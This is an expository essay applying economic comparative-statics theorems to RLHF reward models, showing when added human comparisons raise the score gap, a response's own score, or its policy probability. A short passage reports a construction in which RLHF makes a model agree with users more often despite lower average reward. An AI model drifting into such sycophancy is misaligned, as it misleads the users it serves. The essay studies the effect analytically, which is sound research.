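# Predicting the sign of a learned reward change from structural conditions on the model

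## What it means for feedback to move a reward model the right way

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train a language model to do what people want. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, which is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Adding a judgment in favor of a response often raises its score, as people expect, but Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, found that it can also lower the score. They worked out which versions of the expectation hold and under what conditions.

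When can we predict which way feedback will move a reward model from the model's structure alone? Economists ask the same question about taxes and prices in comparative statics, the study of how an optimum changes when a parameter of the problem changes. A fitted reward model is also an optimum, because fitting minimises a loss, and the human judgments are parameters of that loss.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

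A comparison is a judgment that one response is better than another, and sometimes of how much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

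The usual statistical model of such judgments, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, depends only on the score gap, meaning the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses, then

P(annotator prefers y to z) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the judgments they actually collected:

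loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−gap)) + regularisation.

A comparison with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this sum. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −2, the comparison adds 2.13.

The regularisation term, typically a multiple of the sum of squared scores or squared parameters, serves two purposes. First, it gives a single comparison a best fit. Without it, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew without limit. Second, it sets the overall level of the scores. Comparisons alone cannot do this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they identify only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged, so a statement about the own score, the score of a single response, has no meaning until the level is fixed. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry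 Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, study the simplest case, in which every response has its own free score and the penalty is on squared scores. In that case the fitted scores always sum to zero, so the own score measures how far a response is above or below the average.

Developers usually build a reward model for language by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small part that turns the model's embedding of a response (the list of numbers, or features, by which the model represents it) into one score. In a model like LLaMA 7B, the embedding has 4,096 numbers. Because the model computes scores from these features instead of storing a separate score for each response, it can score responses that nobody has compared. For the same reason, training it on a judgment about two responses also changes the scores of many others.

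### From scores to a policy

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model produces each response to a prompt. In the second stage of RLHF, developers look for the policy with the highest average score, minus a KL penalty: a cost, of weight β, for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. If the training finds the exact optimum, the result has a closed form:

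π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Each response starts at its reference probability and gains or loses probability according to its score. When β is small, even a slight gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability.

A judgment therefore affects the learned reward, which in turn affects the policy, and a guarantee about one step does not carry over to the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward model can combine people's preferences in a desirable way without leading to a policy that does.

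Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages, so developers don't need to build a separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the score gives r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only score gaps, which leaves a loss on the policy itself, with β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) in place of the score. Theorems about the score gap then become theorems about the ratio of two probabilities.

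### Two changes to the data

An annotator can give more feedback in favour of y over z by adding a comparison or by intensifying one already in the data, such as from "slightly better" to "much better". *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls these operations "append" and "update".

Intensifying requires comparisons that come in degrees, and Fageot and colleagues (2023) give a loss for them. If c is the strength of the judgment, say from −1 to 1, the comparison adds Φ(gap) − c · gap to the loss, where Φ is a convex function that depends on how judgments between equally good responses would be distributed. Raising the strength from c to c′ changes the loss by exactly −(c′ − c) · gap, which always decreases as the gap grows.

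Adding a comparison that favours y over z can narrow the gap between their scores. Suppose y already scores 3 above z, and an annotator reports that y is better with strength 0.5. If judgments between equally scored alternatives would be spread evenly from −1 to 1, a gap of 3 corresponds to an average strength of 0.67. The new judgment narrows the gap because it is weaker than that average. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, prove the general rule that the gap rises if and only if the new judgment is stronger than the average the model already implies. Guarantees about adding a comparison therefore usually concern a comparison of the greatest possible strength. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, every comparison has that strength, because an annotator can only pick a winner.

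The same paper extends this framework to ratings, which are judgments of a single response, by treating each rating as a comparison between the response and a learned threshold. A higher rating never narrows the gap between the two.

### Four quantities that might rise

When people say that feedback "worked", they may mean that the score gap rose, that the preferred response's own score rose, that its probability rose, or that the model shows the preferred kind of behaviour more often. Even in tiny examples, some of these can be true while others are false.

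Fageot and colleagues (2025) give an example that can be solved by hand. Each response has a two-number embedding, and its score is a weighted sum of those numbers with learned weights w₁ and w₂. Response A has the embedding (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1), so their scores are w₁, 2w₁ and w₂. An annotator prefers A to B. A's score minus B's is w₁ − 2w₁ = −w₁, which can be increased only by lowering w₁, and w₁ is also A's score.

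Suppose the regularisation is half the sum of the squared weights and this is the only comparison. The loss is then w₁²/2 + w₂²/2 + log(1 + exp(w₁)), which is lowest at w₂ = 0 and w₁ = −sigmoid(w₁) ≈ −0.40. The last two columns show the optimal policy for β = 1 if A, B and C are the only possible responses and start out equally likely.

| Response | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
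|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0 | −0.40 | 33% | 32% |
| B (rejected) | 0 | −0.80 | 33% | 21% |
| C (never compared) | 0 | 0 | 33% | 47% |

The gap between A and B rose from 0 to 0.40, as the annotator would want, but both scores fell. A now ranks below C, which nobody gave feedback on, and C gained all the probability that B lost and a little of A's.

A's probability fell slightly here, but a fall in a response's score does not always lower its probability. Without C, the same two scores would give A a probability of 60%, up from 50%. A response's probability depends on its score relative to those of all its competitors. It is certain to rise only if the response gains on every one of them, which is a much stronger condition than gaining on the one it beat. When training on a preference lowers the probability of the preferred response, researchers call it likelihood displacement,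 and they have seen it in real language models.

The frequency of a kind of behaviour is a further step away, since a kind covers many responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a construction in which responses that agree with the user win most comparisons but have a lower average reward than the rest. For instance, let 80% of agreeing responses score 2, the other 20% score −10, and every non-agreeing response score 0. A random agreeing response then beats a non-agreeing one about 70% of the time, but the agreeing group averages −0.4. Whether a policy trained on these scores agrees more often depends on the KL penalty, β. If half of the reference policy's responses agree, the share rises to 86% at β = 1, where the responses that score 2 dominate, and falls just below half at β = 50, where the average reward determines the direction of change. So neither the win rate nor the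 average reward is enough to predict whether agreement will become more frequent.

### Why it helps to know before training

Fageot and colleagues observe in the 2025 paper that a user who praises an item and then sees it fall might want to withdraw the data, or start reporting tactical preferences instead of honest ones to try to steer the model, as some voters do in elections. Bareilles and colleagues add that such effects complicate the design of data collection. The free-score model of 2023 removes this particular motive by guaranteeing that a response's own score always rises when it wins a comparison by more. Tournesol, a platform whose contributors compare videos to decide which ones a recommender should promote, uses this model.

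Developers have a more practical reason, which is that training takes a lot of compute. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each edit to a reward model as a bet, because a training run takes hundreds of GPU-hours and teams find out only afterwards what the policy produces instead. They test most edits on short runs or not at all. The paper proposes a forecast computed from samples of the current policy and the scores of the old and new reward models, using ideas from the economic theory of supply. This forecast deals only with the second link, since it starts from an already edited reward model. Where a structural guarantee is available, it would be more useful, because it would cover feedback that nobody has given yet.

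### Two methods for signing a change

Comparative statics has two main methods, and the example above is simple enough to show both. We give the comparison of A with B a weight t, where t = 0 leaves it out and t = 1 counts it in full. Without the terms in w₂, the loss is w₁²/2 + t · log(1 + exp(w₁)). We want to know how the w₁ that minimizes this loss changes as t grows.

One method differentiates the optimum. At the minimum the slope of the loss is zero, so w₁ + t · sigmoid(w₁) = 0. The implicit function theorem permits differentiating this equation with respect to t, which gives

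dw₁/dt = −sigmoid(w₁) / (1 + t · sigmoid(w₁) · (1 − sigmoid(w₁))).

The sigmoid and the denominator are both positive, so the minus sign makes the expression negative, and w₁ falls as t grows. With many parameters, the denominator becomes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and calculating the change in the parameters requires its inverse. This makes the signs harder to predict, because the inverse can make a push on one parameter raise or lower any other. The method also needs a smooth loss and a strict minimum, and by itself it covers only small changes. Larger changes can be found by adding up small ones along a path, provided the minimum stays well behaved throughout.

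The other method uses order instead of derivatives. The term log(1 + exp(w₁)) grows with w₁, so raising t increases the loss more at a high value of w₁ than at a low one. If the low value was already better, it remains better, so the best w₁ cannot rise. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the squared penalty, and the conclusion would hold even if the penalty were replaced with a jagged function that has several minima. For problems with several variables, the theory works on a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Its basic result is Topkis's theorem, which *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) applies to decision problems in which the rewards are known from the start.

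No published work seems to apply the lattice theorems directly to fitting a reward model, although the lattice method looks like a natural tool for reward models, whose losses can have many minima. The existing proofs for preference learning mostly use matrices. The free-score proof of 2023 uses diagonally dominant matrices, in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row. The 2025 extension to shared features uses the Laplacian matrices of graphs, and Bareilles and colleagues combine the implicit function theorem with a positive definite Hessian. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024), which concerns an agent who learns with a wrong model of the world, suggests one possible obstacle to the lattice method. It does not use the standard lattice methods because the probability distributions it deals with do not form a lattice in any natural order.

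The obstacle is different for a reward model that produces single scores. A comparison pushes one score up and another down, but *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019), like the classical theory of Milgrom and Shannon that it extends, requires a parameter that favours higher choices throughout. Scores do form a lattice, and with one free score per response, the Bradley-Terry loss also has the right kind of interaction between scores, because raising one never makes it less worthwhile to raise another.

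## The theorems of monotone comparative statics

Economists state these theorems for someone who picks the best option from a set. For a reward model, the objective f is minus the loss, the choice x is the vector of scores or weights that training selects, and the parameter t describes the human judgments. Most of the definitions and short proofs follow Sarver's *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (2023), from a doctoral course at Duke University.

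### Ordering points and sets

A partial order is a relation ≥ with three properties: every x ≥ x; if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z; and if x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x = y. It need not rank every pair. The usual order on vectors compares them coordinate by coordinate, so (2, 3) ≥ (1, 3), but it does not rank (1, 3) and (2, 0).

The join of two vectors, written x ∨ x′, takes the larger number in each coordinate, and the meet, x ∧ x′, takes the smaller. For example, the join of (1, 3) and (2, 0) is (2, 3), and their meet is (1, 0). A set of vectors is a lattice if it contains the join and meet of every pair of its members. A sublattice is a subset of a lattice that is itself a lattice.

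The square of all points with coordinates between 0 and 1 is a sublattice of the plane. The disc of radius 1 is not, since it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their join, (1, 1). For the same reason, a developer who caps the length of the weight vector has a feasible set that is not a lattice. A developer who penalises squared weights instead still chooses from the whole space, which is a lattice. Fixing the level of the scores by requiring them to sum to zero does not give a sublattice either, because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) meet the requirement but their join, (1, 1), does not. Fixing one response's score at 0 does give a sublattice.

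An objective can have several optima, so the theorems compare sets. A set Z is above a set Y in the strong set order if, for every y in Y and z in Z, the meet of y and z is in Y and their join is in Z. For example, {(0, 1), (1, 1)} is above {(0, 0), (0, 1)}, even though they share a point. {(1, 0)} is not above {(0, 1)}, because their meet, (0, 0), is not in {(0, 1)}. For sets with one member each, the strong set order is the ordinary order. When both sets have a greatest and a least member, Z's greatest member is at least as high as Y's greatest, and Z's least member is at least as high as Y's least.

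### Supermodularity and increasing differences

A function f is supermodular in x if, for any two choices x and x′,

f(x ∨ x′) + f(x ∧ x′) ≥ f(x) + f(x′).

If x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), this rearranges to f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), so raising the first coordinate is worth at least as much when the second is high as when it is low. Economists call such variables complements, and they call variables with the opposite interaction substitutes.

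Increasing differences applies the same idea to a choice and a parameter. It requires that whenever x′ is a higher choice than x, the gain from choosing x′ over x, f(x′, t) − f(x, t), does not fall as t rises.

For smooth functions, the signs of cross-derivatives determine whether both conditions hold. A twice continuously differentiable f on the whole space is supermodular if and only if ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 everywhere for every pair of distinct choice variables xᵢ and xⱼ. It has increasing differences if and only if ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂tⱼ ≥ 0 everywhere for every choice variable xᵢ and parameter tⱼ. The test places no restriction on ∂²f/∂xᵢ², so the objective need not be concave. It also places no restriction on how parameters interact with each other, since the person choosing doesn't control them.

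This test shows that the Bradley-Terry objective is supermodular in the scores when they are free parameters, whatever comparisons the data contain. A comparison that y won against z adds −log(1 + exp(−gap)) to the objective, where the gap is r(y) − r(z). The cross-derivative of this term in r(y) and r(z) is s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid of the gap. It is always positive and equals 0.25 at a gap of zero. A penalty on squared scores does not change the cross-derivative.

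If that comparison has weight t, the cross-derivative in t and r(y) is 1 − s, which is positive, but the cross-derivative in t and r(z) is −(1 − s), which is negative. Increasing differences therefore fails for the score of the rejected response.

### Topkis's theorem

Donald Topkis published the basic result in 1978. If the feasible set is a lattice, and f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and t, then the set of optimal choices rises with t in the strong set order.

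The proof takes four inequalities. Let x be optimal at t, and let x′ be optimal at a higher value t′. Call their meet m and their join j. Then:

- f(x, t) − f(m, t) is at least 0, because x is optimal at t;
- f(j, t) − f(x′, t) is at least as large as that difference, because f is supermodular;
- f(j, t′) − f(x′, t′) is at least as large again, by increasing differences;
- this last difference is at most 0, because x′ is optimal at t′.

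The chain starts and ends at zero, so every difference in it is zero. The meet is therefore as good as x at t, and the join is as good as x′ at t′, as the strong set order requires.

To see why complementarity between the choices is needed, take an example from Sarver. Someone chooses x and y to maximise

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

Each unit increase in t raises the marginal return to x by 3 and to y by 1, so increasing differences holds. The cross-derivative in x and y is −2, so x and y are substitutes. Setting both first derivatives to zero gives x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so y falls as t rises. If (x + y)² is replaced by (x − y)², the cross-derivative becomes +2 and the optimum becomes x = (7t + 2)/6 and y = (5t + 4)/6, both of which rise with t.

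| Version | Cross-derivative in x and y | Optimal (x, y) at t = 1 | Optimal (x, y) at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, −(x + y)² | −2 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.33, 0.33) |
| Complements, −(x − y)² | +2 | (1.50, 1.50) | (2.67, 2.33) |

Sarver suggests imagining two managers, one setting x and the other y, who each respond to the other's last choice. When t rises from 1 to 2 in the substitutes version, both managers first raise their choices, x to 1.25 and y to 0.75. The higher x then makes y less worthwhile, and y drops to 0.38. After that, y oscillates towards 0.33, which is below its starting value. In the complements version, every adjustment is upward.

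The sizes 3 and 1 affect the direction of change only in the substitutes version. If a unit of t adds a to the value of raising x and b to the value of raising y, then y falls in that version whenever b is less than half of a. In the complements version, both variables rise for any positive a and b, so we can predict the direction without measuring their sizes.

### Choosing the order

When a condition fails, reversing the sign of a variable sometimes restores it. If x and y are substitutes, then x and −y are complements. This helps when the parameter pushes x up and y down, but not in the example above, where t pushes both up.

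A Bradley-Terry comparison has the opposite problem. The two scores are complements, but the comparison pushes one up and the other down. Reversing the sign of r(z) makes both pushes upward but turns the complements into substitutes. No choice of signs for the two scores satisfies both of Topkis's conditions.

With only two responses, both conditions hold if we change coordinates to the gap u = r(y) − r(z) and the sum v = r(y) + r(z). The comparison depends only on u, and the squared penalty splits into a part in u and a part in v, so the gap rises with the weight of the comparison. This order fails once an annotator compares y with a third response, because the score of y is (u + v)/2 and the extra comparison therefore has a negative cross-derivative in u and v.

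Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, assume no order on the choices. They require only that the preference between any two options changes direction at most once as t rises. They show that, exact duplicates aside, this condition is equivalent to the existence of some order in which choices from every menu rise with t. This order is derived from the objective, so ranking higher in it may not correspond to anything an annotator cares about.

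### The ordinal version

The best choice depends only on how the objective ranks the options. Applying an increasing function to f, even a different one for each t, doesn't move the optimum but can destroy supermodularity or increasing differences. In one of Sarver's examples, a seller with unit cost c faces demand p^(−α) at price p. Profit, p^(−α)(p − c), has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α. Its logarithm, −α log p + log(p − c), has cross-derivative −1/p, so the best price falls as α rises.

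Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced both conditions with versions that use only rankings:

- Single crossing: for x′ > x and t′ > t, if f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t), then f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′), and likewise with strict inequalities. If the higher choice pays at the low parameter, it also pays at the high one.
- Quasisupermodularity: if f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ x′), then f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x′), and likewise with strict inequalities.

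They proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for optimal choices to rise with the parameter and with the feasible set. The conditions are necessary for this to hold for every feasible set S at once: for all t′ ≥ t, and all S′ above S in the strong set order, the optima in S′ at t′ must be above the optima in S at t.

The proof of necessity uses small menus. If S contains only two options, one higher than the other, then requiring the choice from S to rise with t is equivalent to single crossing. Quasisupermodularity follows from comparing the menu {x ∧ x′, x} with the menu {x′, x ∨ x′}. If either condition fails, some pair of small menus gives a choice that moves the wrong way.

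A reward model is trained over one feasible set, usually all weight vectors rather than a set of only two. For a single feasible set, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model that violates them may still respond correctly to every piece of feedback.

In the substitutes example, tripling the penalty from x² + y² to 3(x² + y²) makes the optimal y rise by 1/30 per unit of t instead of falling. The cross-derivative in x and y is still −2, and the objective still isn't quasisupermodular. Penalising each variable separately never changes a cross-derivative, so this regularisation cannot create the complementarity that Topkis's theorem requires. It can still determine the direction of the response by shrinking the indirect effects. The implicit function theorem captures this effect because it uses the magnitudes of the derivatives as well as their signs.

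### Interval dominance

If two-point menus are irrelevant, a weaker condition than single crossing should be enough. Quah and Strulovici (2009) supplied one, interval dominance, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*. Let f be the old objective and g the new one, for a single choice variable. Single crossing requires that, for every lower option x′ and higher option x″, if x″ is at least as good as x′ under f, it is also at least as good under g, and if it is strictly better under f, it is also strictly better under g. Interval dominance requires this only when x″ is at least as good under f as everything between x′ and x″.

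Quah and Strulovici proved that under this condition the optimum rises on every interval of choices. The converse also holds, provided g has a maximum on every closed interval.

One of their examples is a firm that chooses its capacity before it knows demand. Capacity costs 0.2 per unit and the product sells for 1. With demand of 4 and a production cost of 0.2 per unit, profit rises by 0.6 per unit of capacity up to 4, then falls by 0.2 per unit. With demand of 5 and a production cost of 0.7, profit rises by only 0.1 per unit up to 5, then falls by 0.2. The best capacity therefore rises from 4 to 5. Single crossing nevertheless fails, because capacities of 3 and 7 both earn 1.8 in the low-demand case but earn 0.3 and 0.1 in the high-demand case. The interval dominance condition does not apply to this pair, because the intermediate capacity of 4 earns more than either in the low-demand case.

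For smooth objectives, a simple test is whether g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x) for some positive, increasing function α. Quah and Strulovici apply it to the decision of when to stop a project whose cash flow changes sign many times. Lowering the discount rate from δ to δ̄ multiplies the slope of the objective at time x by exp((δ − δ̄)x), which increases with x. The local peaks stay where they are, and the optimal stopping time can only stay the same or move to a later peak. Methods based on concavity cannot give this result, which is relevant here because the losses of neural reward models also have many local optima.

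With several choice variables, interval dominance alone gives a weaker result. Quah and Strulovici (2007), in *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order*, show that if each objective has a unique optimum, the new optimum cannot be below the old one, so some coordinates can fall, but not all of them. To guarantee that no coordinate falls, they also require either the old or the new objective to satisfy an interval version of quasisupermodularity, and the feasible set to be both an interval and a sublattice. The space of all weight vectors meets both conditions on the feasible set, as does a box that limits each weight separately.

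### Feasible sets that are not lattices

Some sets of choices lack the joins or meets that the strong set order requires. In an old example, a consumer faces prices of 1 each. One dollar buys (1, 0) and two dollars buy (0, 2), but their join, (1, 2), costs three dollars, so the strong set order cannot rank the two budgets. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) uses a weaker order that ranks them and gives results for one coordinate at a time. One set of sufficient conditions combines supermodularity with concavity in the directions that leave that coordinate fixed, which restores part of the concavity assumption that the lattice method had removed.

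Che, Kim and Kojima's *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* goes further by replacing the join with the set of minimal upper bounds, meaning upper bounds with no other upper bound below them, and the meet with the set of maximal lower bounds. In the set {(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3)}, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have two minimal upper bounds, (2, 1) and (1, 2), so they have no join. The paper calls a set a pseudo lattice if every pair of points has at least one minimal upper bound and at least one maximal lower bound. Any compact set with a largest and a smallest member is a pseudo lattice. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, including the necessity part, still holds when its definitions are adapted to use these sets of bounds. The disc from earlier is still excluded, because no point in it is above both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

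The main application is to lotteries, and a policy is a lottery over responses. Suppose each response is either accurate or wrong, and either polite or rude. One policy gives an accurate, polite response half the time and a wrong, rude one half the time. Another gives an accurate but rude response half the time and a polite but wrong one half the time. Under stochastic dominance, one policy is higher than another if its average is at least as high on every measure that rewards both qualities. These two policies have more than one maximal lower bound. One is accurate but rude half the time, another is polite but wrong half the time, and both are wrong and rude otherwise. So policies do not form a lattice in this order.

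Che and colleagues also show that averaging over a lottery can destroy even their weakened form of quasisupermodularity. But they prove that the highest and lowest optimal lotteries are deterministic, and that both rise with the parameter, if every deterministic choice is available and the objective is the average of a payoff that is supermodular and has increasing differences. The proof depends on the objective being linear in the probabilities, which a KL penalty is not, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the policy stage of RLHF.

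### Comparing just two problems

Topkis's theorem covers a whole range of parameter values, but a question about one piece of feedback involves only the fits before and after it. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (*Econometrica*), show that neither objective in such a comparison has to be quasisupermodular, as long as some quasisupermodular objective lies between them.

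"Between" here refers to single crossing. If raising the choice improves the old objective, it must also improve the middle one, and if it improves the middle one, it must also improve the new one. For smooth objectives on a box, a sufficient test is that the middle objective is supermodular and each of its slopes lies between the corresponding slopes of the old and new objectives. If single crossing holds strictly on at least one side of the middle objective, every new optimum is at least as high as every old one, even when there are ties.

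One example compares a tax with a subsidy. The case with neither is the middle objective, and only this objective needs the right interactions between choices.

Adding feedback fits this pattern. Let f be the old objective and f + h the new one, where h is the contribution of the new judgment. The old objective can itself serve as the middle function. If f is supermodular and h increases in every coordinate, the optimum rises, however the coordinates interact within h. For example, f = 2x + 2y − x² − y² has its optimum at (1, 1). Adding h = log(1 + x + y), for positive x and y, makes x and y substitutes, so f + h is not supermodular, but the optimum still rises to about (1.15, 1.15).

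The new objective can take the middle role instead, in which case f + h has to be supermodular but f need not be. A developer then has to check complementarity on only one of the two datasets. A comparison between free scores still fails the other part of the test, because its contribution increases in r(y) and decreases in r(z).

### Adding functions together

The ordinal conditions are weaker than the cardinal ones, but they can fail for a training loss because the loss is a sum over data, and adding functions can destroy single crossing. For example, the gain from raising x may satisfy single crossing for each of two judgments, but not for their sum.

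| | Gain from raising x at low t | Gain from raising x at high t |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Judgment 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | +1 | −1 |

Both judgments satisfy single crossing, because one never favours raising x and the other always does. But their sum favours raising x at low t and lowering it at high t.

Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, found the exact condition under which every weighted average of two single-crossing functions is single crossing. Wherever one function is negative and the other is positive, the size of the negative one divided by the positive one must not grow as t rises. In the table it grows from 1/2 to 3/2. Two functions that increase with t always meet this condition, and so do some other pairs, such as t² + 1 and t³. More generally, all weighted averages of a family of functions are single crossing if and only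 if every member is single crossing and every pair meets the ratio condition. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, restate this theorem and correct a misprint in the version published in 2012.

Supermodularity and increasing differences don't have this problem. Each is an inequality between sums of values of f, so if it holds for two functions, adding the inequalities shows that it holds for their sum, with or without positive weights. A developer can therefore check the judgments one at a time. Even if some fail, the total may still pass because cross-derivatives add. For example, −0.10 from one comparison and +0.25 from another give +0.15. An expected value is also a kind of sum, so the same contrast matters when the reward is uncertain.

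The loss of single crossing matters for feedback because a guarantee given in advance has to hold whatever the other annotators say. Sarver proves that, for a single choice variable, f(x, t) − px satisfies single crossing for every number p if and only if f has increasing differences. Other annotators' judgments can add a linear term like −px. In the loss that Fageot and colleagues use for graded comparisons, changing the strength of a judgment adds a multiple of the score gap, which is a multiple of the weight when there is one learned weight and scores are linear. If the other judgments can add any multiple of the weight, positive or negative, single crossing is not enough and we need increasing differences.

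Quasisupermodularity is just as fragile. Amir and Rietzke note that adding an increasing function of just one of the variables can destroy it. For reward models, then, mostly the older, cardinal conditions are worth checking.

### Assumptions to test

To apply these theorems to feedback, we need the following:

1. **An order fixed in advance.** Someone has to decide which direction counts as "up" for every score or weight before seeing the result. This is easy for scores. It is much harder for a weight deep inside a neural network, where a higher value has no obvious meaning.

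2. **A sublattice of feasible choices.** Free scores and unrestricted weights qualify, as do separate limits on each weight. A cap on the length of the weight vector does not.

3. **Complementarity.** Raising one choice variable must not make raising another less worthwhile, and the new feedback must not push any of them down. For a loss that has to absorb arbitrary further data, this means supermodularity and increasing differences, at every point that training could reach.

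4. **Exact optimisation.** Suppose training stops within ε of the best value both before and after the feedback. The four-line proof then shows only that the join of the two fits is within 2ε of the best value after the feedback. On a flat objective, the new fit could be far below the old one and still satisfy this. A local optimum is less of a problem if both fits are the best points in the same box, because the theorem then applies within that box. A cost of moving away from the old weights changes the problem again.

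5. **A weak conclusion, possibly about sets.** "Rises" means "does not fall", so feedback that changes nothing is consistent with every theorem here. If there are ties, training may pick a high optimum before the feedback and a low one after it, even though the set of optima has moved up. Strict single crossing, together with quasisupermodularity when there are several choice variables, rules out that reversal, but the choice can still stay exactly where it was.

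## The gap between two compared responses

We can drop most of the assumptions just listed if we ask only about the score gap between the two responses that the annotator compared. We no longer need an order on the weights, complementarity or a particular architecture. We still need exact optimisation, which is a stricter requirement than it looks.

### Two inequalities

Let L be the training loss before the new comparison, including regularisation, and let h(gap) be what the comparison adds to it. Let θ₀ be parameters that minimise L, with gap g₀, and let θ₁ be parameters that minimise L + h, with gap g₁. Then:

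- L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ₁), because θ₀ is the best fit to the old data;
- L(θ₁) + h(g₁) ≤ L(θ₀) + h(g₀), because θ₁ is the best fit to the enlarged data.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the L terms leaves h(g₁) ≤ h(g₀). In the Bradley-Terry model, h(gap) is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which strictly decreases as the gap grows, so g₁ ≥ g₀.

The gap cannot shrink, whether the model is a table of free scores or a network with billions of weights. L need not be smooth or convex, and the weights can be restricted to whole numbers. If several fits tie for best, every best fit after the comparison has a gap at least as large as that of every best fit before it.

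Suppose, for instance, that training can reach only three fits:

| Fit | Loss on old data | Gap | Loss on new comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10.0 | −1 | 1.31 | 11.31 |
| Q | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 10.87 |
| R | 10.9 | 3 | 0.05 | 10.95 |

P is the best fit before the new comparison, and Q is the best fit after it. A fourth fit with a gap below −1 could never be the best, because it would fit the old data no better than P does and the new comparison worse than P does.

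Intensifying a comparison from strength c to c′ has the same effect, because it adds −(c′ − c) · gap to the loss. Any mixture of added and intensified comparisons also has this effect, if all of them favour y over z and each added one has a strictly decreasing loss.

For a batch of comparisons about different pairs, the argument shows only that their total loss does not rise. Two gaps that start at 0 could end at 2 and −0.5. The total loss would fall from 1.39 to 1.10, even though the second gap would contradict the annotator's judgment.

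### Why a single dimension is enough

This is Topkis's theorem in one dimension. For each number u, let V(u) be the lowest old loss of any fit whose gap is u. Training then amounts to choosing u to minimise V(u) + t · h(u), where t is the weight of the new comparison. Any set of numbers is a lattice, and every function of one number is supermodular because both sides of the defining inequality contain the same two values.

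The remaining condition is increasing differences. The objective to maximise is −V(u) − t · h(u), and its cross-derivative in u and t is −h′(u), which is positive when h is decreasing. V, which contains the whole architecture and all the other data, does not affect the cross-derivative because it does not depend on t.

Topkis's two conditions conflict when the two scores are separate choice variables. Minimising over everything except the gap avoids this conflict, but gives no information about the score of either response.

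The online appendix of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) proves the one-variable fact for smooth functions by integrating their slopes, without any supermodularity condition. It also shows that the optimum must move, using the fact that the slope at an optimum is zero. A similar step works for a reward model. If the gap did not change, θ₀ would fit the enlarged data as well as θ₁ does, so the new loss would have zero slope at θ₀. That is impossible if some small change in the parameters changes the gap, because h then has a nonzero slope at θ₀ while L has zero slope there. The gap therefore strictly rises when the scores and losses are differentiable and the parameters are unrestricted.

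### How fast the gap rises

Bareilles and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives a size as well as a sign. They start from a local minimum where the Hessian H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. They then add a comparison of the greatest possible strength with a small weight ε and find that

change in gap ≈ ε · a · dᵀH⁻¹d.

- **a** is −h′(gap), the force of the push. For Bradley-Terry it is 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.12 at a gap of 2, so a comparison has little effect when the model already agrees with it.
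- **d** is the gradient of the gap, which lists how much the gap changes per unit of each parameter. If scores are linear in the weights, d is the embedding of y minus the embedding of z.
- **H⁻¹d** is the direction in which the parameters move. They move furthest where the old data and the regularisation constrain them least: a direction with curvature 0.01 responds a hundred times as much as one with curvature 1.
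- **dᵀ**, on the left, converts the movement of the parameters back into a change in the gap.

The inverse of a positive definite matrix is positive definite, so dᵀH⁻¹d is positive whenever d is not zero. The sign is guaranteed only because the same d appears on both sides of H⁻¹. For any other quantity, such as the score of y, a different gradient e replaces the d on the left, and eᵀH⁻¹d can have either sign.

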